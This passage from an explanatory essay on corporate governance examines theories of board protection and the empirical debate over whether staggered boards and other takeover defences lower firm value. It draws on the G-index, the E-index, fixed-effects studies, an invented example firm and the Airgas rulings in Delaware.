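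Stout looks for evidence in the rules companies choose. Delaware law puts the board in charge unless the charter says otherwise, yet she had never heard of a large public company that opted out. When companies first sell shares to the public, their founders have good reason to adopt rules that investors will pay for, and their changes to the standard rules almost always give directors more power. An agency-cost theorist can answer that founders and managers write those charters, and that investors may take little notice of them.

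The shareholder votes against staggered boards that Bebchuk cites do not refute Stout's theory. A shareholder who wanted to be bound when the company was young might well vote to be released later, just as Ulysses begged his crew to untie him once he could hear the Sirens. This is also a weakness of the theory, because a defender could explain away almost any sign of shareholder discontent in the same way. Stout acknowledges that many existing tests cannot distinguish between the two models and that the evidence, though she considers it favourable, has not settled the matter.

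The mediating model comes from Stout's earlier work with the economist Margaret Blair. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) begins with a project that needs investments from several people, where each investment is hard to recover and nobody can say how much of the result is due to each person. Blair and Stout call this team production.

Suppose an inventor, an engineer and an investor build a product together. If they agree in advance to take a third each, the engineer gets only $1,000 from extra work that adds $3,000 to the result, so she does less than she should. If they leave the division until the end, each has a reason to spend time and money fighting for a bigger share. They may foresee this fight and never start. A detailed contract could prevent both problems, unless the work is too complex or uncertain to specify.

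In Blair and Stout's solution, all three give up control to someone outside the team. In a public company, they argue, the assets belong to the company itself, and the board decides how to use them and how to divide what they earn. They call the board a mediating hierarchy, a final authority that settles disputes among the people who contribute. They want directors free from direct control by any group, unlike reformers who want employees or creditors to be able to sue or elect directors. William Bratton defends the model in *Team Production Revisited* (2021), arguing that companies must compete in markets but can be productive only if they keep some independence from them.

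Shareholder voting is awkward for this theory because shareholders alone elect the board, which is supposed to referee among all members of the team. Blair and Stout offer two explanations. Shareholders mostly want the same thing, a higher share price, so their elections are less chaotic than a vote among groups with conflicting aims, and a rising price can benefit everyone if the company reinvests its profits. Shareholders also have fewer chances than executives or lenders to bargain with the company directly, and the vote makes up for this. In any case, Blair and Stout consider the vote too weak in most public companies to compromise the board's independence. That last answer becomes less convincing as shareholders' votes become more effective, as with the activist campaigns that Bebchuk studied.

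### The board can still break the promise

All these arguments have the same weakness. Protecting the board stops shareholders from breaking the company's promises but leaves the directors free to break them. A staggered board might stop a new owner from underpaying the employee in the earlier example, but the directors who remain can still pay her 5 instead of 18.

She has to consider both dangers. Suppose the protection cuts the chance that a new owner defaults to 0.2, but there is a 0.6 chance that the board will default if no new owner does. Her chance of being paid in full is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. She expects 9.16, so she does not learn the skill. Even if takeovers were impossible, she would refuse to learn it if she thought the board's chance of default was above 0.62. Anthropic's pause pledge ended in the same way, when an incumbent board voted to drop it.

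A defender of board protection therefore needs another reason to expect directors to keep their word. Most economists would look first to reputation, and Shleifer and Summers credit David Kreps with the leading version of that explanation. Suppose the company makes 12 from each employee it trains and pays as promised. By cheating one employee, it would make an extra 13 but lose the trust of all later ones. If the chance of another such employee is always the same, and the company doesn't discount future profits, honesty is more profitable whenever that chance is above 52 percent. A growing company would easily exceed that threshold. A company in permanent decline might not, even though its employees would need the promise most then.

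If reputation can keep the board honest, it ought to keep a new owner honest too, because an owner who wants to train employees would face the same calculation. Holmström made this point about raiders and managers. He noted that a raider who never made the promise may lose no reputation by breaking it, but he gave this difference little weight. If reputation works equally well for the board and a new owner, the employee gains nothing from a protected board.

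The argument for protection therefore depends on incumbents being more trustworthy than their replacements. Shleifer and Summers defend this assumption by pointing out that people leave tips in restaurants they never expect to visit again, and that most companies raised pensions after the inflation of the late 1970s although no contract required it. They admit in a note that managers may have raised the pensions for the sake of their reputations. Holmström was unconvinced, and thought it would be easy to find cases of managers who betrayed people's trust when it suited them.

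Blair and Stout ask, "If directors are despots, why should they be benevolent?" Part of their answer is that directors want to keep their seats and be invited onto other boards, and that a company will fall apart if it fails to meet the minimum demands of the people it depends on. They also argue that directors have less motive to cheat because the law forbids them to help themselves to the company's money, so a director who cheats the employee out of 13 cannot pocket it. Henry Hansmann had similarly explained that donors trust charities because the managers may not distribute the surplus to themselves.

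This argument is better than the one from reputation because it separates directors from owners. A new owner would keep much of the 13, whereas a director on a fixed fee would get none of it. That separation depends on how the company pays its directors, however. Companies pay directors in shares to reduce agency costs by aligning them with shareholders, but directors paid mostly in shares also gain, much as an owner does, when the company breaks an expensive promise.

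Blair and Stout finally appeal to norms of fairness and trust. They believe directors will often keep their word even when they know they could gain by breaking it, provided that companies choose them carefully and their peers expect it of them. Williamson rejected this kind of explanation, arguing that commercial partners rely on safeguards and calculation, and that talk of trust between them only causes confusion. The norms argument is also weaker for long-term promises. An employee may be able to judge the directors she knows, but those who decide whether to pay her in fifteen years may not have joined the board yet.

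Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel wanted managers to stay passive during takeover bids. Blair and Stout cite them for the view that employees, lenders and others can protect themselves adequately by contract, so directors need to serve only shareholders. A written promise that a court will enforce has a clear advantage over a protected board because it binds the present directors, their successors and any new owner. If the employee could get the 18 in writing, she would not need to care who ran the company.

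Protecting the board is most useful when nobody can describe the promised conduct well enough for a court to enforce a contract. But directors are also hardest to check in those cases. If a promise is too vague for a judge to tell whether the company has kept it, outsiders will often struggle to tell as well, so a board that quietly breaks it may keep its reputation.

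## Does entrenchment lower firm value? What the governance indices found

Critics and defenders of protected boards disagree first about whether companies that have them are worth less than others. Critics expect managers' waste to lower the share price, while defenders expect greater trust in the company to offset at least some of that loss. Both effects may occur in the same company, so only evidence can show which is larger.

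One way to test whether entrenchment lowers firm value is to measure how a company's share price changes when it announces a new takeover defence. But a board often adopts a poison pill because it has heard that a bidder is interested. Investors may guess this from the announcement and push the price up in hope of a takeover, so the price change reflects both that hope and the pill's effect of making a takeover harder.

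### Twenty-four provisions and a decade of returns

Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's *Corporate Governance and Equity Prices* (2003) avoided this problem by following companies for years instead of days. Many American companies had adopted defences during the takeover wave of the 1980s and left them mostly unchanged through the 1990s, so the paper could compare the performance of strongly and weakly protected companies over the decade.

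Their data came from the Investor Responsibility Research Center, which compiled companies' governance rules for institutional investors. They used its volumes for 1990, 1993, 1995 and 1998, which gave them between 1,343 and 1,708 companies at a time. From these they built the G-index, a count of 24 provisions that weaken shareholders' power. Some are company rules, such as a staggered board, and others are state laws that hinder takeovers. A company scores one point for each provision, but secret ballots and cumulative voting help shareholders, so it scores a point for each of these it lacks instead. (Cumulative voting lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so that a large minority can win a seat.) The index doesn't measure how strong a provision is, so a company that requires 51 percent of the votes for a merger gets the same point as one that requires 95 percent.

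The average score was about 9. Gompers and colleagues put companies with 5 points or fewer in a "Democracy" portfolio and companies with 14 or more in a "Dictatorship" portfolio. In 1990 there were 158 Democracy companies, including IBM, Wal-Mart and PepsiCo, and 85 Dictatorship companies, including Kmart, Time Warner and GTE.

A dollar invested in the Democracy companies in September 1990 would have grown to $7.07 by the end of 1999, compared with $3.39 in the Dictatorship companies. Some of this gap might have had nothing to do with governance, so Gompers and colleagues adjusted for the market's overall movement, company size, the ratio of book value to share price, and recent share-price momentum. Economists call the remaining return an abnormal return. An investor who bought the Democracy companies and sold the Dictatorship companies short (borrowed their shares and sold them, hoping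 to buy them back for less) would have earned an abnormal return of 0.71 percent a month, or about 8.5 percent a year.

That figure gives large companies more weight, and it falls to 0.45 percent a month when every company counts equally. The result also depends on the companies with extreme scores. Across the full range of scores, the economists found no statistically significant relation between the index and returns.

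Protected companies also had a lower Tobin's Q. In 1990, each extra point on the index was associated with a Q 0.022 lower, and by 1999 the difference was 0.114. These companies had thinner profit margins and slower sales growth, yet they spent more on capital projects and bought more companies. This spending looks like the waste that critics would expect, but Gompers and colleagues doubted that the managers were building empires, because sales were growing slowly. They thought the managers might have been spending to hold off decline.

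None of this proves that the provisions caused the damage. Companies had chosen their own defences, so, as the economists put it, "we cannot make strong claims about causality". They considered three explanations. The provisions may have led to waste that investors had not foreseen. Managers who saw trouble coming in the 1980s may have adopted the provisions to protect their jobs. Or the provisions may have been common at companies that did badly for other reasons.

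Gompers and colleagues found no sign that insiders at protected companies sold more of their own shares than insiders at other companies, which they probably would have done if they had foreseen trouble. Differences between industries explained a sixth to a third of the gap in returns. The economists could not tell whether the provisions caused the rest or were a symptom of something harder to measure, such as a culture of managerial power.

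They did rule out one explanation for the underperformance, which is that shareholders in protected companies lost the chance to sell to a bidder at a high price when hostile takeovers became rare in the early 1990s. Suppose that in 1990 these companies had a 30 percent chance of a takeover at a 30 percent premium, and that the chance then vanished. That chance would have been worth 9 percent of the share price, which is about one year's underperformance, but the gap lasted for more than nine years.

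### How six provisions made the list

A company could score a point on the G-index for a rule that hardly mattered. Bebchuk and colleagues tried to find which of the 24 provisions accounted for the results. They first looked at shareholder votes on advisory resolutions in 2003 and 2004 for provisions that shareholders had often challenged and usually voted against. Resolutions against staggered boards passed in 91 percent of votes, those against poison pills in 72 percent and those against golden parachutes in 62 percent. Resolutions against supermajority rules passed every time. These resolutions covered the rules for mergers, charter amendments and bylaw amendments together, which the index counts as three provisions.

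The other 18 provisions had attracted little opposition. Shareholders had submitted no resolutions against 13 of them in those two years, and four more had faced three resolutions at most. Many resolutions called for cumulative voting, but only 7 percent passed. Bebchuk and colleagues also interviewed six leading takeover lawyers to check that their six choices were plausible.

The votes came at the end of the period that Bebchuk and colleagues studied. By then, shareholders could have seen which companies had done badly and turned against whatever rules those companies had. Bebchuk and colleagues also changed their reason for choosing the six provisions. In a 2004 draft, they had called their selection of the same six "theory-driven", which suggests that they had the list before they adopted the voting test. If researchers choose provisions after seeing how companies performed, the resulting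 index will fit those years better than others. The best check is to test the same six provisions on later years.

For the main test, Bebchuk and colleagues used 8,015 yearly observations of companies from 1992 to 2002. About half the companies scored 3 or more on the E-index. Between 7 and 13 percent scored zero, depending on the year, and so few scored 6 that the researchers combined them with those that scored 5. They used regression to estimate how Q differs between companies that have different scores but are the same in other measured traits, including size, age, profitability, debt, research spending, insiders' shareholdings and the number of other provisions.

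Q fell at every step up the index. The table shows the estimated difference in Q from a company that scores zero. The middle column compares different companies, and the last column compares each company with itself as its score changed.

| E-index score | Between companies | Within a company over time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.092 | −0.056 |
| 2 | −0.146 | −0.065 |
| 3 | −0.155 | −0.077 |
| 4 | −0.206 | −0.104 |
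| 5 or 6 | −0.282 | −0.107 |

These figures are hard to turn into money. Bebchuk and colleagues say they subtracted the median Q in a company's industry from the company's own Q and took the logarithm of the result. Taken literally, that is impossible for any company below the median, because negative numbers have no logarithm. The table's ordering is therefore more useful than the size of the differences. The researchers also ran the test year by year without the logarithm, and on average each extra point went with a Q lower by 0.102.

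### Scoring one company

Suppose a manufacturer called Harrow Tools has a staggered board, a poison pill, golden parachutes for its executives and a two-thirds vote requirement for mergers. A simple majority of shareholders can amend its bylaws, and amending its charter requires no supermajority. Harrow has four of the six provisions, so its E-index score is 4.

At 0.102 a point, the expected gap in Q between Harrow and a similar company with none of the provisions is 0.408. If the other company has a Q of 1.80, Harrow's would be about 1.39. If each company's assets have a book value of $500 million, investors would value the other company's at $900 million and Harrow's at $696 million, a difference of $204 million.

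The estimate had the same sign in all eleven years, but its size varied widely. In 1992 each point was associated with a difference of 0.028, which would make the gap $56 million. In 1999, near the height of the technology boom, the difference was 0.327 a point, which would make the gap $654 million. Without 1998 and 1999, which were unusual years, the average falls from 0.102 to about 0.065 and the gap to about $130 million.

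The estimate also does not mean that Harrow would gain $204 million by repealing its defences. When Bebchuk and colleagues followed the same companies over time, each added provision was associated with less than half the difference in firm value that they had found between companies. Even this smaller figure is weak evidence about staggered boards, because companies rarely adopted or dropped them in those years. It mostly reflects provisions that changed more often, such as golden parachutes and limits on bylaw amendments.

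### Staggered boards alone, and the eighteen that did not matter

Bebchuk and Cohen had already tested staggered boards separately in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005). Holding the other provisions constant, they found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Q. Consistent with this, Faleye found that share prices fell when companies announced a staggered board, and Guo, Kruse and Nohel found that they rose when companies announced plans to abolish one.

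All six takeover lawyers regarded the staggered board as a key defence, but it did not have the strongest link with Q. When Bebchuk and colleagues estimated each provision's contribution separately, the coefficient for a staggered board was −0.030, compared with −0.071 for a supermajority merger requirement. They warn against reading much into such differences, because companies with one provision tend to have others, which makes the separate contributions hard to estimate. They are confident only that each of the six provisions contributes something.

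The other 18 provisions showed no such pattern. As a group, they were associated with a very slightly higher Q. When tested individually, 17 of them never had a statistically significant negative coefficient. The exception was a rule that stops a buyer from using surplus pension money to pay for a takeover. Its results were mixed, and by 2002 only 1 percent of companies had it.

One of the 17 provisions bears directly on promises to outsiders. It lets directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders when someone tries to buy the company, and it covered about a tenth of the companies. Its estimated effect on Q was close to zero in every test. Investors apparently did not value companies less for letting their boards consider employees or the public. But the provision only permits directors to consider these interests and does not commit them to anything, so the result does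 not show what investors would pay for a company whose board had made a binding promise.

None of the six provisions in the E-index is a promise of that kind either, so a company could entrench a rule about its products in its charter and still score zero.

### What the researchers claim about cause

Bebchuk and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the six provisions lower a company's value. Managers of a company whose value is already low have more reason to fear a takeover bid, so they may be more likely to adopt defences. Bad managers might also both depress the share price and adopt defences to protect themselves.

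To see whether this could explain the whole relationship, the researchers compared each company's 1990 score with its Q between 1998 and 2002. A low valuation in 2000 cannot have caused a company to adopt a defence ten years earlier. Companies with high scores in 1990 had a lower Q at the end of the decade, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting Q. This rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, but a lasting weakness that investors had not fully recognised in 1990 could produce the same result.

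They add that even if a company's low value came before its takeover defences, the defences might keep it low by deterring a bidder who would run the company better.

"What Matters in Corporate Governance?" also conjectures that the four provisions limiting shareholders' votes do reduce value, while poison pills and golden parachutes partly show which managers were worried. The paper's tests do not settle this.

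### The returns that disappeared

The E-index also predicted returns. Between September 1990 and the end of 2003, an investor who bought companies with a score of zero and sold short those with scores of 5 or 6 would have earned an abnormal return of 0.60 percent a month, or about 7 percent a year, if all companies were weighted equally, and 0.84 percent a month if larger companies were given more weight. Unlike the G-index, the E-index also predicted returns in the middle of its range. Buying every company that scored 2 or less and selling short all the rest would have earned 0.27 percent a month. Bebchuk and colleagues tested sixteen similar strategies based on the other 18 provisions, and none produced a return they could distinguish from zero.

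Entrenchment can lower a company's value without lowering its shareholders' returns. Suppose a company with an entrenched board will earn $8 million a year indefinitely, while an otherwise identical company will earn $10 million. If investors know this and want a 10 percent return, they will pay $80 million for the first and $100 million for the second, and shareholders in both will earn 10 percent. The entrenched company's shareholders will do worse only if investors overlook the difference and pay $100 million for each company, and then only until the entrenched company's price drops to $80 million.

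*Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang, 2010) extended the data to 2008 and found that neither index predicted returns after 1999, although companies with high scores still had a lower Q and weaker operating performance. Its explanation is that investors had learned how much worse the protected companies would perform. They did not know this in 1990, when the defences and the court rulings behind them were still new. By about the end of 2001 enough of them did, and share prices had adjusted.

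If investors underestimated the difference during the 1990s, companies' profit announcements should have surprised them. The researchers examined share prices around tens of thousands of quarterly announcements. Until the end of 2001, investors reacted more favourably to announcements from companies with few defences than to those from well-protected companies, but afterwards they reacted about equally to both. Analysts' forecasts showed a similar change.

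The timing also fits. Newspaper coverage of corporate governance jumped in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and institutional investors began to submit many more governance resolutions. The Gompers study had circulated since August 2001, and both the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* had reported its trading strategy. The researchers' estimates of when investors had learned enough to remove the extra returns averaged out at October 2001.

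Much else changed around then, including the collapse of technology shares. Diavatopoulos and Fodor, in *Does Corporate Governance Matter for Equity Returns?*, attribute part of the 1990s result to large companies and the Nasdaq bubble. They also found that the relationship reversed when they extended the sample, so that protected companies did better. Investors' learning alone would have reduced the difference in returns to zero, not reversed it. Investors may have marked protected companies down too far, or the original returns may have been due more to the technology boom than to governance. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang found the same change after 2001 when they left out technology companies, which is evidence against the second explanation.

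The gap in Q matters more to the dispute over entrenchment than the extra returns do. The returns reflected investors' surprise and had to end once it wore off, whereas critics of entrenchment would predict a lasting gap in Q. The gap persisted in years after the researchers had chosen the six provisions, which partly answers the worry about how they chose them. But it would also persist if the provisions were only a sign of poor management. The learning explanation doesn't rule this out, since investors may have learned to spot badly run companies without reading their charters.

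### What the score measures badly

The E-index gives every provision the same weight. Bebchuk and colleagues did this for simplicity, and they accept that some provisions may matter more than others, or matter more in combination. A company with a staggered board and a poison pill scores 2, as does a company with golden parachutes and a supermajority requirement for charter amendments, but a bidder would find the first far harder to take over. The estimates by level also show how rough the count is. Scores of 0 and 1 are associated with a difference of 0.092 in the researchers' logarithmic measure, while scores of 2 and 3 are associated with a difference of only 0.009. Different weights would probably not change the overall direction, because all six provisions have negative coefficients on their own, but they could easily change the estimate for a particular company, including Harrow Tools.

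The poison pill raises a more basic problem because a board can adopt one at any time, even after a bidder appears, without asking shareholders. A company with no pill therefore still has what the legal scholar John Coates called a "shadow pill". Yet the 41 percent of companies in the sample that had no pill in 2002 scored one point lower than they would have with one. If Harrow withdrew its pill, its score would fall to 3 and its estimated value would rise by $51 million, even though its board could bring the pill back the same day.

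The takeover lawyers did see some advantages in having a pill in place. It spares the board a decision in the middle of a fight, and it warns bidders that the board will resist. Because institutional investors dislike pills, a board that keeps one may be showing how much it worries about a takeover. The pill's negative coefficient may therefore reflect the kind of board that adopts a pill more than the protection the pill provides. This concern applies to only one of the index's six provisions, and the other five are still associated with a lower Q when the pill is accounted for separately.

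Both indices also depend on the accuracy of the same source. Gompers and colleagues warned that the Center did not update every company in every edition and sometimes inferred rules from other filings because it lacked the charter or bylaws. They called the data noisy but saw no reason to expect systematic bias. Frankenreiter, Hwang, Nili and Talley later found coding errors in governance data of this kind.

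How much such errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose half of all companies have a staggered board, and the data are wrong about one company in ten, at random. Each group would then contain 10 percent misclassified companies, and the measured difference in Q would be 80 percent of the true one. Random errors therefore tend to make a real effect look smaller, and they are unlikely to create a false one that persists year after year. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If compilers looked harder for defences at companies already in trouble, they would record more of them there, and the index would appear to predict poor performance even if the defences had no effect.

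Researchers also left companies with dual-class stock out of the indices, because a founder with most of the votes hardly needs a staggered board. These companies made up less than 10 percent of the Center's list in the 1990s, so their absence does not undermine the results for the rest. But it removes many of the most firmly entrenched people in American business, so the estimates cannot show whether a founder's control lowers a company's value. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, was in the Democracy portfolio in 1990 with a score of only 3, and it dropped out of the sample when it created a second class of shares.

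These findings may not apply outside the United States either. Homanen and Liang (2018) built a "global entrenchment index" and tested it and other governance measures on more than 20,000 companies in 47 countries. They found that the relation between firm value and some governance practices varied substantially.

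## Cause or correlation? The tests that followed

Companies with staggered boards and other takeover defences had a lower Tobin's Q in the 1990s than companies without them. Researchers on both sides have reproduced that result, but they disagree about whether the defences or the low value came first. The low value may have led to the defences (reverse causation), because directors of a company with a low value have more reason to fear a bid.

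A third factor might also cause both the defence and the low value. *Settling the Staggered Board Debate*, by Amihud, Schmid and Davidoff Solomon, compares the problem to a study of irrigation. Farmers who water carefully also tend to fertilise carefully, so a study that ignored fertiliser would overstate the effect of water on the crop. Similarly, a study of staggered boards that ignored poor management could overstate how much the boards lower a company's value.

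Much of the later research examined only one component of the E-index, the staggered board. Companies adopted staggered boards in a wave in the 1980s and abandoned them in another from 2003 onward, so researchers could compare companies before and after each change.

### Three kinds of comparison

A cross-section compares different companies at the same time. Harrow Tools, the invented manufacturer with four of the six defences, has an estimated Q of 1.39, against 1.80 for a similar company with none. A cross-section shows the gap of 0.41 but not whether Harrow was already worth less before it adopted its defences.

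A firm fixed effect is a regression term that accounts for whatever stays the same about a company from year to year, so researchers in effect compare each company with its own past. If Harrow's Q was 1.30 before it staggered its board and 1.39 afterwards, the measured gain is 0.09. But this method cannot separate the effect of staggering the board from that of anything else that changed at Harrow in the same years, such as the arrival of a better chief executive. Researchers usually subtract the movements that all companies share in a given year, but this doesn't help if Harrow belongs to a group that did unusually well. If other struggling manufacturers went from 1.30 to 1.45 without staggering their boards, Harrow gained 0.06 less than they did. Harrow's result can therefore be a loss of 0.41, a gain of 0.09 or a loss of 0.06, depending on the comparison.

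In a natural experiment, a court or legislature changes the rules for some companies and not others, for reasons unrelated to the companies' performance. Researchers then compare the two groups. This is usually the best available evidence about cause, but it covers only the companies the change reached, and only for as long as it lasted.

### Following companies through both waves

The standard data on company defences began in 1990, after the first wave had ended. Martijn Cremers and Allen Ferrell, one of the E-index's three designers, collected records back to 1978 by hand. Their 2014 article, *Thirty Years of Shareholder Rights and Firm Value*, confirmed over the longer period that companies with weaker shareholder rights had lower values. But Amihud and colleagues note that it also found higher values at companies with staggered boards, which suggested that staggered boards might not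 belong among the E-index's six provisions.

In *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2013) followed 3,023 companies from 1978 to 2011. Companies with staggered boards were still worth less than those without them, but within the same company, Q rose by 6.3 percent after it adopted a staggered board and fell by as much after it dropped one.

Cremers and colleagues attributed the contradiction to reverse causation. Companies with a low value were more likely to adopt a staggered board, and they estimated that a drop of one standard deviation in value could account for 30 to 58 percent of adoptions, depending on the statistical model. When they controlled for each company's earlier Q in their cross-section, the estimated effect of a staggered board shrank from −0.041 to −0.008, which they could not distinguish from zero.

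This second test is less persuasive than it looks, because Q moves slowly and a company's earlier Q already reflects most of any harm that a long-standing staggered board has done. If four-fifths of a difference in Q carries over from one year to the next, a new loss of 0.008 every year eventually adds up to 0.04, which is almost the whole original gap. The finding that low value came before adoption is better evidence of reverse causation, because a staggered board cannot lower a company's value before the company adopts it.

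In a second draft, *Staggered Boards and Firm Value, Revisited* (2014), Cremers, Litov and Sepe lowered their estimate of the gain to 3.7 percent. They also introduced the argument, which Cremers and Sepe later developed, that a staggered board lets shareholders commit themselves to waiting. They acknowledged that they had no directly causal evidence.

Cremers and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from entrenchment by looking at staggered boards that give directors little protection. Shareholders can abolish a staggered board on their own if it is in the bylaws, but usually need the directors' cooperation if it is in the charter. Staggered boards also did little to obstruct bidders until Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the poison pill in 1985. The association with value was about the same for both kinds of staggered board, and the same before and after the ruling. They took this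 as evidence against the entrenchment view, because if staggered boards harmed companies by protecting directors, they should do the most harm where they give the most protection.

The result counts equally against their own view. A staggered board that shareholders can abolish on their own commits them to very little, so it should create less value than one they cannot. Bebchuk and Cohen's 2005 study, by contrast, had found that staggered boards in charters were associated with lower firm value and those in bylaws had no significant effect, as critics of entrenchment would predict.

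### What the published paper claimed

In the final version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*, Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) cover 1978 to 2015. Their abstract no longer includes a claim that companies in general gain value from a staggered board. They studied changes to and from staggered boards and report no evidence that adopting one reduces value. They also report a positive relation between adopting a staggered board and value for companies engaged in innovation and companies where relationships with stakeholders matter more.

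Elsewhere the researchers still claimed an average gain. In *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*, a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Cremers and Sepe describe a "statistically and economically significant positive impact on firm value" from adopting a staggered board. The published paper's fixed-effects estimate for 1996 to 2015 puts a company's Q 0.098 higher with a staggered board than without one. For a company with $500 million in assets, that would be worth $49 million. Few companies adopted staggered boards in those years and many dropped them, so the estimate mostly describes what happened to companies that gave up the protection.

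The paper's results on stakeholders bear most directly on whether protection makes a company's promises more believable. Cremers and Sepe tested whether a staggered board adds value by shielding long projects from investors who undervalue them or by reassuring the company's partners (the bonding hypothesis).

The researchers found no sign that the gain was larger at companies with many short-term institutional investors, as it should have been if shielding managers were the main benefit. The gain was larger at companies that had a large customer, belonged to a strategic alliance or had especially productive employees. It was also larger at companies that invested heavily in innovation and intangible assets. The researchers concluded that both explanations might be right but that the evidence favoured bonding. The inference is indirect, because companies with a large customer differ from others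 in many ways, and Q measures how investors valued the company, not what the customer did.

### Changing the controls

In 2018, Amihud and colleagues set out to show that neither camp's results would survive reasonable changes in method. Using data on up to 2,961 companies from 1990 to 2013, they began by comparing across companies. With Bebchuk and Cohen's control variables, companies with staggered boards had a Q 2.3 to 2.5 percent lower than those without. When the researchers added further controls, including sales growth, profit margins, how easily investors could trade the shares, and membership of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the estimated gap fell to 1.5 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

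In models that included the other five provisions in the E-index, the estimated Q discount for companies with staggered boards fell again, to between 0 and 1.3 percent. Companies with staggered boards tend to have more of the other provisions too, so if a study leaves those out, its estimate for staggered boards will also reflect whatever those provisions represent. Each of the five was still associated with a Q 2.3 to 2.8 percent lower.

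This result is strange because a bidder would fear a staggered board more than any of the other five provisions. Golden parachutes rarely stop a takeover, and any board can adopt a poison pill when it needs one. Amihud and colleagues therefore suspect those five provisions are symptoms of poor management, or of managers who know their company is in trouble. They also found that companies with slower sales growth, thinner margins and poorer past share returns were more likely to have staggered boards.

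The estimated loss of 1.5 percent is not statistically significant, but that does not prove the true effect is zero. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3.5 percent to a gain of about half a percent. This range rules out a very large average loss but not a modest one, which could still be hundreds of millions of dollars for a big company.

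Thomas Bates, David Becher and Michael Lemmon had reached a similar view by a different method in 2008. They estimated how much staggered boards discourage bids, and calculated that removing this deterrent would raise companies' value by only 1.1 percent. If they are right, lost takeovers cannot explain most of the gap that Bebchuk and Cohen found. The rest would have to come from lax management that staggered boards permit at companies nobody is trying to buy, or from differences unrelated to the board.

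Amihud and his co-authors also tried an instrumental variable, a standard remedy when companies choose the thing a researcher wants to study. The researcher looks for something that influences the choice but has no other connection with the outcome, and uses only the part of the choice that it explains. Their instruments were the state where a company was incorporated and its share returns over the previous three years, and they again found no significant effect. Past returns are a doubtful instrument because they seem likely to be related to a company's value in other ways, although the researchers report that returns did not predict Q once other measures of performance were in the model.

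### Splitting the sample

To test the opposing camp's finding, Amihud and colleagues repeated the fixed-effects comparison. Over the whole period, they too found that companies were worth more with a staggered board, by 2.5 to 4 percent, and most of these estimates were statistically significant. But using fixed effects means assuming that a company's unmeasured qualities stay constant, which is hard to believe over twenty-three years, so they split the period in two to let those qualities differ between the halves. The estimates for the first half were mostly negative, those for the second half were positive, and none was statistically significant.

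Cremers, Sepe and Masconale replied in *Is the Staggered Board Debate Really Settled?* (2019) that splitting the data at 2002 had discarded most of the useful evidence. Hardly any companies changed their boards between 1991 and 2002, so a method that relies only on such changes could not detect an effect in those years. The split also prevented before-and-after comparisons for companies that changed their boards around 2002.

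They tested this objection by creating 10,000 artificial datasets that resembled the real data, with staggered boards assigned to companies at random. The fixed-effects method seldom found an effect when they had built in none, but it often missed an effect that they had built in. Such a test has low statistical power, so a negative result is weak evidence that no effect exists.

Their second method compares a company's Q shortly before its board changed with its Q a few years later. The table shows how the estimates from both methods vary with the first year of data. All samples end in 2015. A positive number means companies were worth more with a staggered board.

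| First year of data | Fixed effects, difference in Q | Change in Q over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.098 | 0.135 |
| 1998 | 0.097 | 0.123 |
| 2000 | 0.067 | 0.138 |
| 2001 | 0.051 (not significant) | 0.120 |
| 2003 | 0.024 (not significant) | 0.112 |

Cremers and colleagues attribute the decline in the middle column to a loss of statistical power as the sample shrinks. But low power mainly makes an estimate less certain and does not by itself explain why the estimate fell by three-quarters. Another explanation fits the decline at least as well.

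### The rise and fall of the largest companies

In *Board declassification and firm value* (2017), Emiliano Catan and Michael Klausner questioned statistics suggesting that dropping a staggered board destroys value. Boards and shareholders must normally both agree to the change, so if the statistics were right, hundreds of boards and their shareholders had done themselves serious harm. From 2005 to 2016, boards proposed the change about 73 times a year, and shareholders approved it with more than 90 percent of the vote. Directors and investors may have been foolish, or directors may have feared losing votes if they resisted, but Catan and Klausner thought it more likely that the statistics were misleading.

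They studied more than 2,200 companies from 1996 to 2015, of which over 400 had dropped their staggered boards. Using the usual fixed effects, they also found that Q fell after the change, by 6.5 percent. But this result came mostly from very large companies, which had dropped their staggered boards earlier and more often than others. The largest companies' Q had risen steeply relative to smaller companies' in the four years before 1999, then declined for years, whatever kind of board they had. Comparing each company only with its own past and with the average company would therefore make the change of board look like the cause of the decline.

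When Catan and Klausner compared each company with others of similar market value in the same year, the loss from dropping a staggered board disappeared. Companies that spent heavily on research had seemed to lose the most, but their loss also disappeared when they were compared with other research-heavy companies.

This explanation also accounts for the shrinking estimates in the middle column of the table. Data that start in 2003 leave out the years when large companies were unusually valuable, which data that start in 1996 include. The 10,000 artificial samples could not have revealed the problem, because Cremers, Sepe and Masconale assigned staggered boards to companies at random, but in reality the largest companies were the most likely to drop them. The estimates in the right-hand column are harder to dismiss because they hold steady even in data that start in 2003. They could still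 reflect the decline of large companies, which continued after that year, because the method adjusts for the average movement in Q but not for the separate movement of the largest companies.

Catan and Klausner add that there was no matching rise in Q in the 1980s, when companies were adopting staggered boards. Their study covers only companies that dropped staggered boards and leaves out 56 that adopted them, partly because many did so in a merger or another deal that would confuse the results. Their findings therefore undermine the claim that abolishing staggered boards was costly, but do not show what happens when a company adopts one.

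The Shareholder Rights Project, a Harvard Law School programme that Bebchuk directed, provided another test. It helped institutional investors press 129 companies in the S&P 500 to drop their staggered boards, and 121 did. In a 2017 working paper, Cremers and Sepe reported that these companies lost value afterwards, while others that dropped their staggered boards in the same years had no significant loss. Bebchuk and Cohen replied that the results, properly read, gave no evidence that the changes reduced value. The project chose which companies to approach, so its targets may have differed from the others in ways that affected their later value. The loss was also confined to targets that spent heavily on research, and Catan and Klausner had already found that separate trends in Q among such companies could produce a false result.

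### Two rulings in Delaware

In October 2010 a Delaware court briefly weakened many staggered boards at once. Air Products was trying to buy a rival, Airgas, whose staggered board stood in the way. Airgas's shareholders had adopted a bylaw that moved the next annual meeting forward to January, and the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld it. A bidder must win two elections to gain control of a staggered board, and for a company that normally met in September, such a bylaw would cut the wait between them from a year to about four months. Several weeks later the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the ruling, restoring the full delay.

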